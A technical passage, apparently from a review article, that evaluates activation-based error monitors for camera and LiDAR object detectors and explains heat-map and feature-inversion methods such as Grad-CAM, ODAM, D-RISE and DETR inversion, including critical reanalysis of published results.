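| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K → KITTI | 0.59; 86.3% | 0.33; 85.2% | 0.48; 99.9% | 0.64; 0.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI → BDD100K | 0.66; 13.1% | 0.43; 94.4% | 0.52; 90.7% | 0.43; 1.0% |
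| YOLOv8, BDD100K → KITTI | 0.67; 31.7% | not tested | 0.59; 0% | 0.54; 47.9% |
| YOLOv8, KITTI → BDD100K | 0.53; 62.1% | not tested | 0.50; 0% | 0.52; 12.8% |

On a single dataset, monitors based on pooled statistics, full maps or pruned maps reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.92. On a new dataset, the range is 0.33 to 0.66 for FCOS and Faster R-CNN and 0.50 to 0.67 for YOLOv8. Several of these results are below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Reversing a monitor's scores would turn an AUROC of 0.33 into 0.67, but an engineer would need annotated frames from the new dataset to know that the scores should be reversed.

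A monitor can achieve a missed-error rate of 0 percent by flagging every frame. In KITTI's test set of 1,496 frames, FCOS made errors in 98. Flagging every frame would catch all 98 but also raise 1,398 false alarms, so fewer than 7 percent of the alarms would be right. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that the monitors with low missed-error rates and low AUROCs did something close to this. The monitors with missed-error rates near 100 percent did the opposite and flagged almost nothing.

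Both failures can arise from a cut-off that no longer suits the data. Suppose a monitor's score is a weighted sum *w*·*z* + *b* of its input features *z*, and a new camera adds the same offset δ to the features of every frame. Every score then changes by *w*·δ. The ranking of the frames and the AUROC stay the same, but a large enough change puts all the scores on one side of the cut-off. A few hundred annotated frames would be enough to choose a new cut-off. This might help the full-map monitor for YOLOv8 that flagged every error on KITTI, since its AUROC of 0.59 indicates that the ranking still contained some information, but it can't help a monitor with an AUROC of 0.50.

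The published results for FCOS and Faster R-CNN also seem to have the training and test sets reversed in the first three columns. In the rows labelled as tests on BDD100K, the nonzero missed-error rates in those columns are 2/98, 14/107, 97/107 and 101/107. The denominators match the numbers of error frames in the KITTI test set. Two monitors in those rows that flagged everything have an F1 score of 0.0655, which equals 98/1,496. The results for pruned maps seem to be labelled correctly, because their F1 scores fit the share of errors in the named dataset. With the directions corrected, pooled statistics have the highest AUROC in all six comparisons instead of five.

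The detector apparently changed along with the images. The number of errors on the KITTI frames is exactly the same as for the detector trained on KITTI, which would be very unlikely if Yatbaz and colleagues had run a detector trained on BDD100K on those frames. The monitor therefore seems to have learned from the activations of one trained detector and then received those of another. This means the test combines data transfer with detector transfer, although the shared pretrained backbone may have kept the channels roughly aligned for FCOS and Faster R-CNN.

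What counted as an error also differed between the datasets. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) gives two reasons why a detector's accuracy can fall on a new dataset: the images look different, and the datasets name or divide their classes differently. Merging the classes into vehicles and people reduced the class mismatch, but annotators still left different objects unmarked, such as distant ones in KITTI. Errors were also far more common on BDD100K, where FCOS failed in about half of the test frames.

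The 2020 video study by Rahman and colleagues is closer to a test of data transfer alone. It reported AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on unfamiliar datasets, though some of its figures are inconsistent. The cross-channel monitor in the table, a single-frame version of the study's monitor, reached at most 0.50. Channel reordering can't explain this failure, because an average over all channels is the same in any order. The other differences are the loss of the ten-frame window, the changed scale of the activations after retraining, and the changed error labels. Nobody has tested these separately.

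### Why pooled statistics kept more of their value

Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that their learned features need to be simpler to transfer to another dataset. The pooled statistics are few and contain no positions, whereas the much larger network that takes full or pruned maps as input can learn the layout of a scene. KITTI's images are more than three times as wide as they are tall, and BDD100K's are much less elongated, so a pattern that depends on where the road meets the sky would not transfer. A mean or maximum over the whole map is less sensitive to such differences. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. One test would be to shuffle the positions in the full maps before training.

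The advantage is also modest in practice. The best result for Faster R-CNN is an AUROC of 0.66, probably on the KITTI test set. The missed-error rate for that result implies that the monitor caught 93 of 107 errors. If the published F1 score is the overall share of correct decisions, as its value of 0.0655 suggests, the monitor also flagged 1,005 of the 1,389 good frames. About 8.5 percent of its alarms would then be correct, compared with 7.2 percent for frames flagged at random. Pooled statistics still helped to rank frames, but not well enough for a useful alarm.

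### Adjusting to changed conditions

Instead of hoping that a monitor survives a shift, researchers can include shifts in its training. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, did this for a small YOLOv10 model that detects people. They didn't try to predict single errors. Their monitor estimates how well the detector performs under the current conditions at each possible confidence cut-off, using one image without annotations. They built it in four steps:

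1. Degrade annotated COCO images in 17 ways, including blur, noise, fog and pixelation, at several strengths.
2. Run the unchanged detector on each group of images and measure its recall, precision and false positives at many cut-offs.
3. Pool three levels of the feature pyramid into channel means and maxima, and train a small network to predict the curves of the image's group.
4. For a new image, use the predicted curves to choose the detector's own cut-off.

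The new images came from the same 18 conditions (the 17 degradations and the unaltered images). The predicted precision–recall curves had an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.128 when the same prediction was used for every image. The detector's F1 score, averaged over the conditions, rose from 0.641 with a cut-off chosen on clean images to 0.660 with the monitor. The best fixed cut-off for each condition, chosen with the test annotations, would have given 0.662.

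Lowering the cut-off from 0.26 to 0.175 for all images achieved about two thirds of this gain without a monitor, reaching 0.654. The adaptive version also found more people mainly by accepting weaker detections. Over all test images, recall rose from 51 to 57 percent, while false positives more than doubled, from 0.15 to 0.33 per image.

When Becker and colleagues replaced the cut-offs predicted for individual images with a single predicted cut-off per condition, the F1 score stayed at 0.661. The monitor had evidently learned to recognise the kind of degradation from the pooled activations, but had learned little about the particular image. A frame-level error monitor could succeed in the same way on a mixed dataset. It could flag foggy frames because the detector often fails in fog, without being able to distinguish the foggy frames that contain an error from those that don't.

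Becker and colleagues also tested conditions that were missing from the training data. When they trained on degradation strengths 3 and 5 and tested on strength 4, the average curve error was 0.085, a third lower than the fixed prediction's 0.128. The reduction was 64 percent for conditions that were in the training data. They then trained monitors on 307 conditions and tested them on 650 new combinations of two degradations. As a control, they used a lookup that finds the most similar training conditions and returns a mixture of their stored curves. The monitor had a slightly lower average error because it made fewer large mistakes, but the lookup was better for 54 percent of the combinations. A learned monitor can do worse than the fixed prediction when conditions are far from those in training.

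Results are better for recipe transfer. Becker and colleagues trained new monitors for two larger detectors, YOLOv10-m and YOLO11-m, and again reduced the error of the curves involving false positives by 76 to 85 percent relative to the fixed prediction. One exception was YOLO11-m on pixelated images, where the predicted curve failed at low cut-offs. They also trained monitors on natural differences in scene and time of day in BDD100K, but these monitors improved the choice of cut-offs only slightly.

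*Beyond Uncertainty* groups degraded frames by the strength of the degradation and clean frames by their blur, and gives each group its own alarm threshold for the error monitor. This corrects the kind of offset that makes a monitor flag every frame, but it doesn't improve the ranking within a group. During an operation, a system would also have to estimate the strength of the degradation from the image. Becker and colleagues also found a need for calibration when they limited false positives to 0.1 per image. The uncalibrated monitor exceeded this limit in about 10 of the 18 conditions. A monitor calibrated on validation images exceeded it in none, but could still do so under new conditions.

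### Laser scanners

Recipe transfer to another sensor tests whether the same kinds of activation pattern are useful when the input isn't a photograph. A laser scanner, or LiDAR, records a 3D cloud of points. Detectors such as PointPillars and CenterPoint sort the points into a grid seen from above and run convolutions on it. In their early-layer study, Yatbaz et al. trained monitors on activations from different depths of PointPillars on KITTI and CenterPoint on nuScenes, a larger set of scenes from Boston and Singapore. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object.

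| Input to the monitor | KITTI, PointPillars: AUROC | nuScenes, CenterPoint: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled statistics of the last layer | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Grid before the backbone | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Middle layer | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Last layer | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| All three maps combined | 0.83 | 0.93 |

The earlier maps did better than the last layer on both datasets, which fits the argument that fine grids suit sparse points. They also made the monitor slower, which took 11.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor with the grid before the backbone and 1.8 milliseconds with the last layer. The higher AUROCs on nuScenes could come from either the dataset or the detector, because both change together.

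They could also come from the error label. Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, report that when every missed object counts, 98 percent of the nuScenes frames are errors, as are 63 percent of KITTI's. The nuScenes monitor then has to recognise the rare frame in which CenterPoint missed nothing, and such frames probably contain few objects. The middle-layer monitor recognised 79 percent of them and caught 91 percent of the errors. But if 98 percent of the test frames were errors, a frame without an alarm still contained a missed object about 85 percent of the time:

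$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.094}{0.98 \times 0.094 + 0.02 \times 0.79} \approx 0.85$$

The AUROC of 0.93 is the highest in the table, but a car still could not rely on the absence of an alarm to mean that a frame was safe.

*Integrity Monitoring* makes the label more relevant to driving by counting only objects in an ellipse around the car, 50 metres long and 20 metres wide. The share of error frames falls to 33 percent on KITTI and 75 percent on nuScenes. Yatbaz and colleagues compared two ways of focusing the monitor on this area. One removes all laser points outside the ellipse and runs a copy of the detector's backbone on the rest. The other keeps the full point cloud and changes only the labels. Removing the points gave a higher AUROC on nuScenes (0.81 against 0.77) but a lower one on KITTI (0.74 against 0.83). With only one detector per dataset, they can only guess at the reason. They suggest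 that distant regions with few points confuse the monitor on nuScenes, whereas KITTI has less to exclude because its annotations cover only the area ahead of the car.

Pooled statistics, which had held up best when camera monitors were moved to a different dataset, did badly here. With the points outside the ellipse removed, their AUROC on KITTI was 0.62 and they detected only 6 percent of the errors. With those points kept, they detected 94 percent but also flagged 85 percent of the good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that averaging simplifies a sparse map too much. In their early-layer study, far less than 1 percent of the activations were above zero. If a channel has an activation of 4 in one cell out of 10,000, its mean is 0.0004, and a second activation of the same size raises it only to 0.0008. Activation shaping has no effect on such a map, because when more than 99 percent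 of the values are zero, the 90th percentile is also zero and there is nothing to prune.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues also used channel statistics from CenterPoint to predict misses before they occur. With all three recorded layers, the AUROC was 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 half a second ahead and 0.668 two and a half seconds ahead. The monitor may only have recognised current misses, because an object that the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later. A test restricted to frames in which the detector had so far found everything would show whether the monitor can predict new misses. Yatbaz and colleagues name the onset of errors as future work.

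### Segmentation

Segmentation networks label regions instead of drawing boxes, so researchers usually define failure as poor overlap between the labelled region and one drawn by an expert. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) applies multi-layer monitoring to networks that outline tumours in medical scans. It records activations at early, middle and deep layers and converts them with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent each activation pattern with a few active features. A small classifier then predicts failure from the features of all these layers.

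The reason for using several layers is similar to the one Keser and Knoll give for street images. Noise and poor contrast should affect the early layers, while an irregular or blurred tumour boundary should affect the deeper ones. The classifier also ranks the features by their contribution to its prediction, which could suggest why a scan was difficult. Here the recipe transfers to a new task, with a monitor trained for that segmentation network. This doesn't indicate that the features learned from scans correspond to anything in a street detector.

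### Spectral drift in image classification

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, proposes a signature that would not depend on particular channels. The idea is that activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when a classifier is about to make a mistake. Spectral drift measures this change as

$$D_k = \lVert F(A_k) - F(A_{k+1}) \rVert_2$$

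where $A_k$ contains the activations at the *k*-th recording point and *F* is a short-time Fourier transform, which measures how quickly the values rise and fall along short stretches of the flattened map. The two sets of activations usually differ in size, and the definition doesn't specify how to make them comparable.

Arunan measured drift in a ResNet-50 that classified 94 percent of CIFAR-10's images correctly. The mean was 6.99 for misclassified images and 6.86 for correct ones, a difference of 1.9 percent. With 10,000 images, even a difference this small is statistically significant, but significance doesn't make it useful for recognising individual errors. The relevant measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation, which Arunan gives as 0.16. If drift follows a normal distribution with the same variance in both groups, then

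$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.113) \approx 0.55$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The published means and standard deviations imply a *d* of only about 0.13, which would give 0.54. Drift alone is therefore barely better than guessing.

The full monitor adds wavelet coefficients, which describe the activations at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A recurrent network combines these from five recording points. The average AUROC over three random seeds was 0.79, but the individual runs gave 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96, so one did no better than chance. With only three runs that differ this much, the average is unreliable. Arunan also trained the monitor on misclassified images from the validation set and reports its AUROC on the same set, without describing how the training and test images were kept apart. If they overlapped,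 the two high values partly reflect memorisation.

Even the successful runs offer little support for spectral drift. When Arunan repeated the run that had reached an AUROC of 0.91 without the Fourier features, the AUROC rose to 0.96. The two versions trained for different lengths of time, so the increase may not be due to removing the features, but the monitor clearly didn't need them. Removing the wavelets lowered the AUROC by 0.04, and removing the statistics lowered it by 0.03. These changes are also small compared with the differences between seeds.

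The comparison with confidence is also doubtful. Arunan reports an AUROC of 0.505 for the classifier's highest class probability, which is about the same as guessing. Although classifiers are often overconfident, they usually assign a lower probability to the images they get wrong, and on CIFAR-10 this score normally does far better than guessing. Another baseline, which measures the distance of an image's features from those of the training classes, has an AUROC of 0.327. Reversing this score would raise its AUROC to 0.673, higher than every other baseline in the study. The score should be high for unusual images but is higher for correctly classified ones, which suggests a mistake in the evaluation, perhaps a wrong sign. Until someone repeats the baselines, the reported lead of 25 to 30 percentage points over confidence-based methods isn't reliable evidence that activations predict errors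 better.

The recipe failed on the first new network, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. The AUROC was 0.519, close to chance. Arunan suggests that the method needs a deeper network with richer intermediate activations. But one of the three ResNet-50 runs also ended at chance, so the ResNet-18 result could equally be another failed training run.

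## Turning activations into images and heat maps

To explain why a detector missed a pedestrian beside a parked van, a researcher has to turn the activations into something a person can inspect. The researcher can reconstruct an image from them, which shows roughly what information a layer still contains, or compute a heat map, which shows the image regions that influenced one output.

### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

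Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a method called deconvolution to trace single activations back to the image. They chose one activation in an image classifier, set all the others in its layer to zero, and passed the result backwards through the network. Going back through a layer takes up to three steps:

1. Undo the max pooling. On the way forward, the program records the position of the largest value in each window. If a window contained 1, 3, 0 and 8, the program puts the reconstructed value where the 8 was and zeros in the other three cells.
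2. Set negative values to zero, as the network itself does.
3. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally, so that each value spreads over the cells that the filter originally covered.

The result resembles a small piece of the photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus used such pictures to find artefacts in the second layer of an earlier classifier, which came from a stride of four in the first layer. They reduced the stride to two and the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels, and the classifier became more accurate.

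Deconvolution pictures can be sharper than the information the network uses, because the recorded max-pooling positions help restore outlines but are never passed to the network's later layers. A crisp pedestrian in the picture therefore doesn't prove that the detector's head received equally detailed information. This matters less in a ResNet backbone, which has only one max-pooling layer.

A strong activation may also have little to do with the output. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The channel with the strongest response in the top convolutional layer reacted to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel. Tracing back the strongest activation to explain a mistake could therefore lead to a feature that had little effect on the mistake.

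### Inverting a whole set of features

Feature inversion reconstructs an image from all the features of a layer or an image patch at once. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, defined the goal as finding an image whose features match the given ones:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \lVert \phi(x) - y \rVert^2$$

where *y* holds the given features and φ is the calculation that turns an image into features. They worked with histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), the most popular features for detection before convolutional networks took over. HOG is a fixed, hand-designed description that counts the directions of edges in small cells of the image.

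Searching for *x* directly gave poor results, so the team learned two paired dictionaries from about a million image patches. One contains about a thousand small image patterns, and the other contains each pattern's HOG features. To invert *y*, the program finds a few HOG entries whose weighted sum is close to *y*, then adds up the matching image patterns with the same weights.

People could recognise some of these reconstructions. Volunteers who sorted reconstructed patches of real objects into 20 classes were right 38 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the usual HOG diagram and 5 percent for guessing. With the reconstructions, their accuracy was 68 percent on patches showing people but only 9 percent on those showing potted plants.

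*Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up, produces several images for the same features. It penalizes similarity between the images, so they differ as much as possible while their features stay close to *y*. The differences indicate which details the features don't determine. In the inversions of a man's HOG features, for instance, his head moves slightly from one image to the next, because HOG doesn't record where in a cell an edge lies. The team also inverted the last pooling layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier. The resulting images were blurry but kept rough shapes and colours.

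One of their examples, which bears on the pedestrian in the shadow, is a photograph of a man in a room so dark that the background looks black. In the inversion, a wall, a lamp post and a chair appear behind him, because HOG amplifies faint edges and largely ignores overall brightness. A region too dark for a person to make out may therefore be clear in the features, so an explanation such as "the shadow hid the pedestrian" could be wrong even if it seems obvious from the photograph.

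Inversion can also add details the features don't contain. HOG has no explicit colour information, but when Vondrick and colleagues trained the dictionaries on colour images, the reconstructions often had green grass and blue sky. The colours came from the training images, in which certain edge patterns usually occur with grass or sky. Inversion could add objects in the same way, so a shape in a reconstruction may be a plausible guess based on its surroundings.

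### Following errors through DETR

*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* applies inversion to a complete detector, a DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. DETR has four main stages. The backbone produces feature maps, the encoder mixes information from across the image, the decoder collects information about each possible object, and the prediction head outputs boxes and class scores. For each stage, the researchers trained a separate inverse network to recover the stage's input from its output, minimising

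$$L_j = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_{j-1} - N_j^{-1}(x_j) \rVert^2$$

where $x_j$ is the output of stage *j*, $x_0$ is the image and $N_j^{-1}$ is the inverse network. To obtain an image from the decoder's output, they apply the inverse decoder, the inverse encoder and the inverse backbone in turn. The older approach trains a separate network from each stage all the way back to the image, which for DETR would take 358 million parameters instead of 96 million.

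Missed objects tend to fade in these reconstructions. A bicycle and some potted plants that are clearly visible in the photographs become fainter after the backbone and the encoder, and disappear after the decoder. For false positives, such as a second fire hydrant or a second stop sign that DETR wrongly reported, the reconstructions from later stages contain more and more features of the wrong class.

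To see how common this was, the researchers randomly selected 200 errors on COCO and judged by eye whether each showed the expected pattern.

| Error | Pattern visible | Pattern not visible | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missed objects (fading) | 92 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 false positives (features of the wrong class) | 97 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the inverse of the prediction head receives only boxes and class scores. If no box has a high score for the bicycle, the reconstruction is unlikely to contain one, and if DETR has detected a fire hydrant, the inverse network is likely to draw it. By the last stage, then, missed objects will almost inevitably fade somewhat and false ones will become somewhat stronger. Knowing the stage at which each error first became visible would be more informative, but the counts don't separate the stages.

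The study also does not report a matching sample of correct detections, and correctly detected objects change a lot in the reconstructions too. A grey giraffe turns yellow, and a person wearing a tie gains a suit. Bollards and a picture frame that DETR did not report disappear, as does the missed bicycle. The researchers suggest detecting errors by comparing reconstructions with the original image, but a monitor that raised an alarm whenever an object disappeared would also raise one for the bollards and the picture frame.

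As with HOG, some of the content in the reconstructions comes from the inverse networks. The researchers replaced the backbone features of 20 percent of the grid cells with noise, and the inverse backbone filled the gaps so plausibly that the affected cells were impossible to identify. In another test, the inverse network received only the most confident class for each detection, and its reconstruction showed a dark shape resembling a person beside a horse. A reconstruction can therefore show an object whose features are gone.

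Conversely, an object that fades from the reconstructions after the backbone may still be present in the features, in a form that the inverse network didn't recover. When the researchers ran DETR on images reconstructed from the backbone, its average precision was only 5 points out of 100, so the reconstructions had lost most of what DETR needs to find objects. The researchers found the same general changes in colour and shape when they trained the inverse backbone with two other measures of error, so these trends weren't due to one training method. They acknowledge that it is still hard to attribute a change in the image to a particular stage.

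A sequence of reconstructions could still suggest where to look for the cause of the missed pedestrian. If the pedestrian is visible in the reconstruction from the backbone's output but not in the one from the encoder's, the encoder is a better place to start than the camera. An experimenter would then have to change the encoder's activations to find out whether they caused the miss.

### From a class to a single box

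Heat maps avoid the problem of invented content because they only mark regions of the original photograph. Grad-CAM, a widely used method from 2017, was designed for image classifiers. It weights each feature map by its influence on a class score *Y* and adds up the weighted maps:

$$w_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{i,j,c}}, \qquad M_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, A_{i,j,c}\Big)$$

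Here $A_{i,j,c}$ is again the activation of channel *c* at position (*i*, *j*). The gradient ∂*Y*/∂*A* measures how much the score *Y* would change if that activation rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel. *M* is the resulting heat map.

Grad-CAM's averaging is a problem for detectors because it discards information about which object mattered. Suppose a channel that responds to legs has a map of only two cells, one at pedestrian A and one at pedestrian B, each with an activation of 4. The score of the box around A has a gradient of 0.5 at A and 0 at B. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to 0.25 and multiplies both activations by the result, so the heat map for A's box has a heat of 1 at both pedestrians.

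Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, keep a separate weight for every position:

$$M_{i,j} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c \Phi\Big(\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_c}\Big)_{i,j} A_{i,j,c}\Big)$$

where Φ smooths the gradients over neighbouring cells, because raw gradients are noisy. The amount of smoothing depends on the size of the detected object. Without smoothing, the heat in the example is 0.5 × 4 = 2 at pedestrian A and 0 × 4 = 0 at pedestrian B.

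*Y* can be any number that the detector computes for a box, such as its class score or the position of its right edge, so one box can have a separate map for each attribute. For correct detections, Zhao and Chan found that the class score depended mostly on the centre of the object, while the positions of the box's edges depended mostly on the object's outer parts. The method works on feature pyramid maps and on the output of RoI pooling, where it produces a seven-by-seven map for one candidate box.

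Their error examples show how separate maps can help explain a detector's mistakes. In two cases, the detector placed the right edge of a surfboard's box too far to the right. The map for that edge marked a person's leg in one case and the horizon in the other. In another photograph, the detector correctly reported a bed but also reported a bench that wasn't there, and the map for "bench" marked the metal frame at the foot of the bed. In a third, a person was repairing a wheel beside two parked motorcycles. The detector reported a motorcycle where the person was, and the map marked parts of the two real ones. Each map suggests a cause that an experimenter could test by editing the photograph, for example by removing the parked motorcycles.

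The sign of the gradient also matters when explaining errors. FCOS, the detector in most of these experiments, measures the distance from a central point to each edge of a box. Setting negative sums to zero keeps only the features that push an edge outwards. If a "person" box covers just the pedestrian's legs, the features that pulled its upper edge inwards are more relevant. Zhao and Chan can show these features by reversing the sign of the gradient, though users in their study found such maps the least helpful for understanding a box.

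Zhao and Chan also trained detectors to produce cleaner heat maps. Their training adds a penalty if two boxes on the same object have different maps, and another if boxes on different objects have similar ones. This reduces the heat that spills over to neighbouring people in a crowd. But the training changes the detector, so the maps no longer explain the original one. The training also discourages the use of context, as Zhao and Chan note, and context led to the false motorcycle detection.

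The maps can also prevent some missed detections. When two people stand close together, ordinary non-maximum suppression often deletes one of their boxes because the boxes overlap. Zhao and Chan keep both boxes if their heat maps are very different, and delete a box with little overlap if its map is almost the same as another's. They tested this on the 21,208 people in CrowdHuman, a set of crowded scenes, whose boxes strongly overlapped someone else's. FCOS found 61.6 percent of them with ordinary suppression and 75.1 percent with the special training and the new rule. Without the special training, the new rule still found 72.1 percent but let through more false positives. For Faster R-CNN, the share rose from 64.2 to 68.2 percent. The activations evidently contained information about which person each box belonged to, which ordinary suppression does not use.

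### Explaining an object that has no box

A missed pedestrian has no box in the output, so there is no obvious score to use as *Y*. D-RISE, introduced by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solves this by letting the researcher specify the missing detection. It needs no gradients or activations and works as follows:

1. Describe the target by the annotated box and the label "person".
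2. Create 5,000 random masks, each of which hides about half of the image in coarse patches.
3. Run the detector on each masked image and compare all its candidate boxes with the target.
4. Give each mask a weight equal to the similarity of the best candidate.
5. Add up the masks with these weights. A region becomes hot if the detector comes closer to the target when that region is visible.

The similarity between the target *t* and a candidate *j* is

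$$s(t,j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot \cos(P_t, P_j)\cdot O_j$$

where *L* is a box, *P* a list of class probabilities and *O* the objectness score, which D-RISE leaves out for detectors that don't output one. The cosine is 1 if two lists of probabilities have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a cosine of 0.3 and an objectness of 0.5 has a similarity of 0.12. If hiding the van raised the cosine to 0.6, the similarity would double to 0.24. Masks that hide the van would then get more weight, and the van would appear as a cool region, which would suggest that it had interfered with the detection.

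In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a detector missed a backpack, but the heat map for the missing box highlighted the backpack's straps. They infer that the detector recognised relevant features but lost the object in a later step, perhaps suppression. A map that highlighted no relevant region would suggest that the detector had never learned the necessary features. These inferences are reasonable first guesses, but Miller and colleagues' algorithm can identify the failed step directly from the candidate boxes, so the heat map is mainly useful for showing which part of the image mattered.

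D-RISE doesn't need access to the network's layers, but it uses candidate boxes from before suppression and the confidence cut-off. A commercial detector that returns only final detections might return no box near the missed pedestrian for most masked images, leaving little to compare. Because the masks only hide parts of the image, they can show that the detector relied on the pedestrian's legs, but not whether it would find the pedestrian if the shadow were brighter.

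Miller and colleagues found that when Faster R-CNN misses an object, it has usually computed a well-placed box for it and then discarded the box. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because they have no output to start from. That is true of the final output, but a researcher could use the discarded box's "person" score as *Y* in ODAM. To see what kept the score low, the researcher would look at the negative part of the map, or at the map for the background score. If the proposal network failed, the objectness score of the nearest anchor could replace the "person" score. Zhao and Chan's error examples all involve boxes that the detector reported, so this use of ODAM still needs testing.

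ODAM would have clear practical advantages. It takes about 2 milliseconds per box, whereas Zhao and Chan needed about three minutes per image for D-RISE with FCOS. They also compared how well the maps single out one object:

| Method | Heat on other objects, COCO | Hottest point inside the right box, COCO | Users who identified the right person, CrowdHuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 77.0% | 26.7% | 14.2% |
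| D-RISE | 71.0% | 82.6% | 60.7% |
| ODAM | 34.8% | 91.9% | 94.0% |

The first column gives the share of the heat inside annotated boxes that fell in other objects' boxes. For the last column, users saw a heat map and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. The COCO results cover only objects that FCOS had located almost perfectly, with an IoU above 0.9, so they don't show that ODAM explains errors equally well. A map that stays inside the right box may also misrepresent what the detector used, and testing for this requires interventions.

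### Comparing the maps of two detections

For a wrong label or a badly placed box, a researcher can compute one heat map for the detector's actual output and another for the correct answer. Subtracting the second from the first gives a difference map, in which positive values mark regions that supported the error more than the correct answer.

Petsiuk and colleagues subtracted one D-RISE heat map from another to explain detector errors. One detector had drawn too large a box around an umbrella, and the difference map marked the handle. Another detector had labelled a television as a microwave, and the difference came mainly from the television's surroundings. Each of the original maps would also have marked much of the object, since the detector needs the object for either answer. Subtraction removes this shared part and leaves a smaller region to test.

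The method requires the correct answer, so it works only for known errors. The two maps must also be on the same scale, because if one is twice as strong overall, their difference mostly reproduces the stronger map.

A false positive on the background has no correct box to compare it with, but its heat map can still help show what triggered it. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images with a blue dot at one corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot onto the background of a test image, the model detected a fire hydrant there, and D-RISE highlighted the dot.

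### False positives that resemble correct detections

Vondrick and colleagues reconstructed images from the HOG features of the most confident false alarms of the deformable parts model, a leading detector before R-CNN. The errors make no sense in the original photographs, where the detector had reported a car in a patch of sea water, people among cherries, and chairs on buses. In the reconstructions, however, the sea water looks like a car, and all the other false alarms they show also look like correct detections. They concluded that the features were responsible for these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove them.

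The evidence for this strong conclusion is limited, even for HOG. If it held for convolutional detectors, it would be a serious problem for error monitors, which can't separate cases with identical activations.

Part of the resemblance follows from how the team chose the examples. The deformable parts model scores a patch by how well its HOG features match learned templates, so the most confident false alarms for "car" were bound to look somewhat like cars. The inversions may exaggerate the resemblance because they build every image from common patterns and lose fine detail, so two patches with measurably different features can look alike.

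An experiment in the 2015 paper supports this objection. Vondrick and colleagues took about 5,000 of the detector's top detections per class, of which roughly a fifth were correct, and asked 25 people to judge each one from its inverted HOG features alone. The volunteers ranked the car detections about as well as the detector did and the chair detections slightly better. The detector seemed to have the most room for improvement on cats. The volunteers did slightly worse than the detector on people, perhaps because humans easily see figures in abstract pictures. Where they did better, the detector must not have used all the information in the HOG features about which detections were false. The volunteers were almost always right when they saw the original photographs of chairs, so HOG had also discarded a great deal of information.

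The team analysed false alarms only with HOG, whose features stay the same however much training data there is. A convolutional network learns its features from the data, so more or better training images could change those features so that they separate sea water from cars. Even if a convolutional detector's false positives looked just as convincing, more data might still help.

There is some evidence that they do look convincing. In the DETR study, 97 of 100 false positives took on features of the wrong class in the later stages. *FFAM* found a similar resemblance in a convolutional detector for laser scans. Its heat maps combine two measures for each cell of the 3D feature map. To obtain the first, the program approximates the matrix of activations *F*, which has one row per cell, as a product of two smaller matrices without negative numbers:

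$$F \approx UW$$

Each of the 64 rows of *W* is a recurring pattern of channels, and *U* gives the strength of each pattern in each cell. The first measure is the sum of a cell's values in *U*, which is high if the cell contains many patterns. The second is the total size of the gradients at that cell for one detection. *FFAM* rescales both measures and multiplies them, so a cell is hot only if it contains many patterns and influenced the detection.

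To compare correct and false detections, the researchers scaled and aligned the boxes of each class and averaged their heat maps. For correct detections, the heat concentrated at the four corners of cars, the head and shoulders of pedestrians, and the head and back of cyclists. The average maps of false positives looked much the same, though the researchers did not report a numerical measure of similarity.

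The definition of a false positive probably contributes to this result. For cars, *FFAM* counts any detection with an IoU of 0.7 or less as false. If a car is four metres long and the detector's box is the right size but 75 centimetres too far forward, the IoU is 3.25/4.75 ≈ 0.68. This box contains most of a real car, so its heat map resembles that of a correct detection. The sample may therefore include many slightly misplaced boxes as well as detections of things that weren't there. Averaging the heat maps of these two groups separately would show whether a bush mistaken for a pedestrian also has a hot "head" and "shoulders".

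The heat maps also leave out information that could separate the two groups. Rescaling removes differences in overall strength, so a weak response and a strong one can produce the same map. *FFAM* uses the size of each gradient without its sign, so features that support the detection and features that count against it both appear hot. A monitor that reads the activations directly has access to both kinds of information.

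Nakaya and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that activations can still be used to distinguish false positives from correct detections. Their pooled features consistently improved the ranking of background errors, so the false positives in that study can't have had the same features as correct detections, even if a person might see no difference in a reconstruction or heat map.

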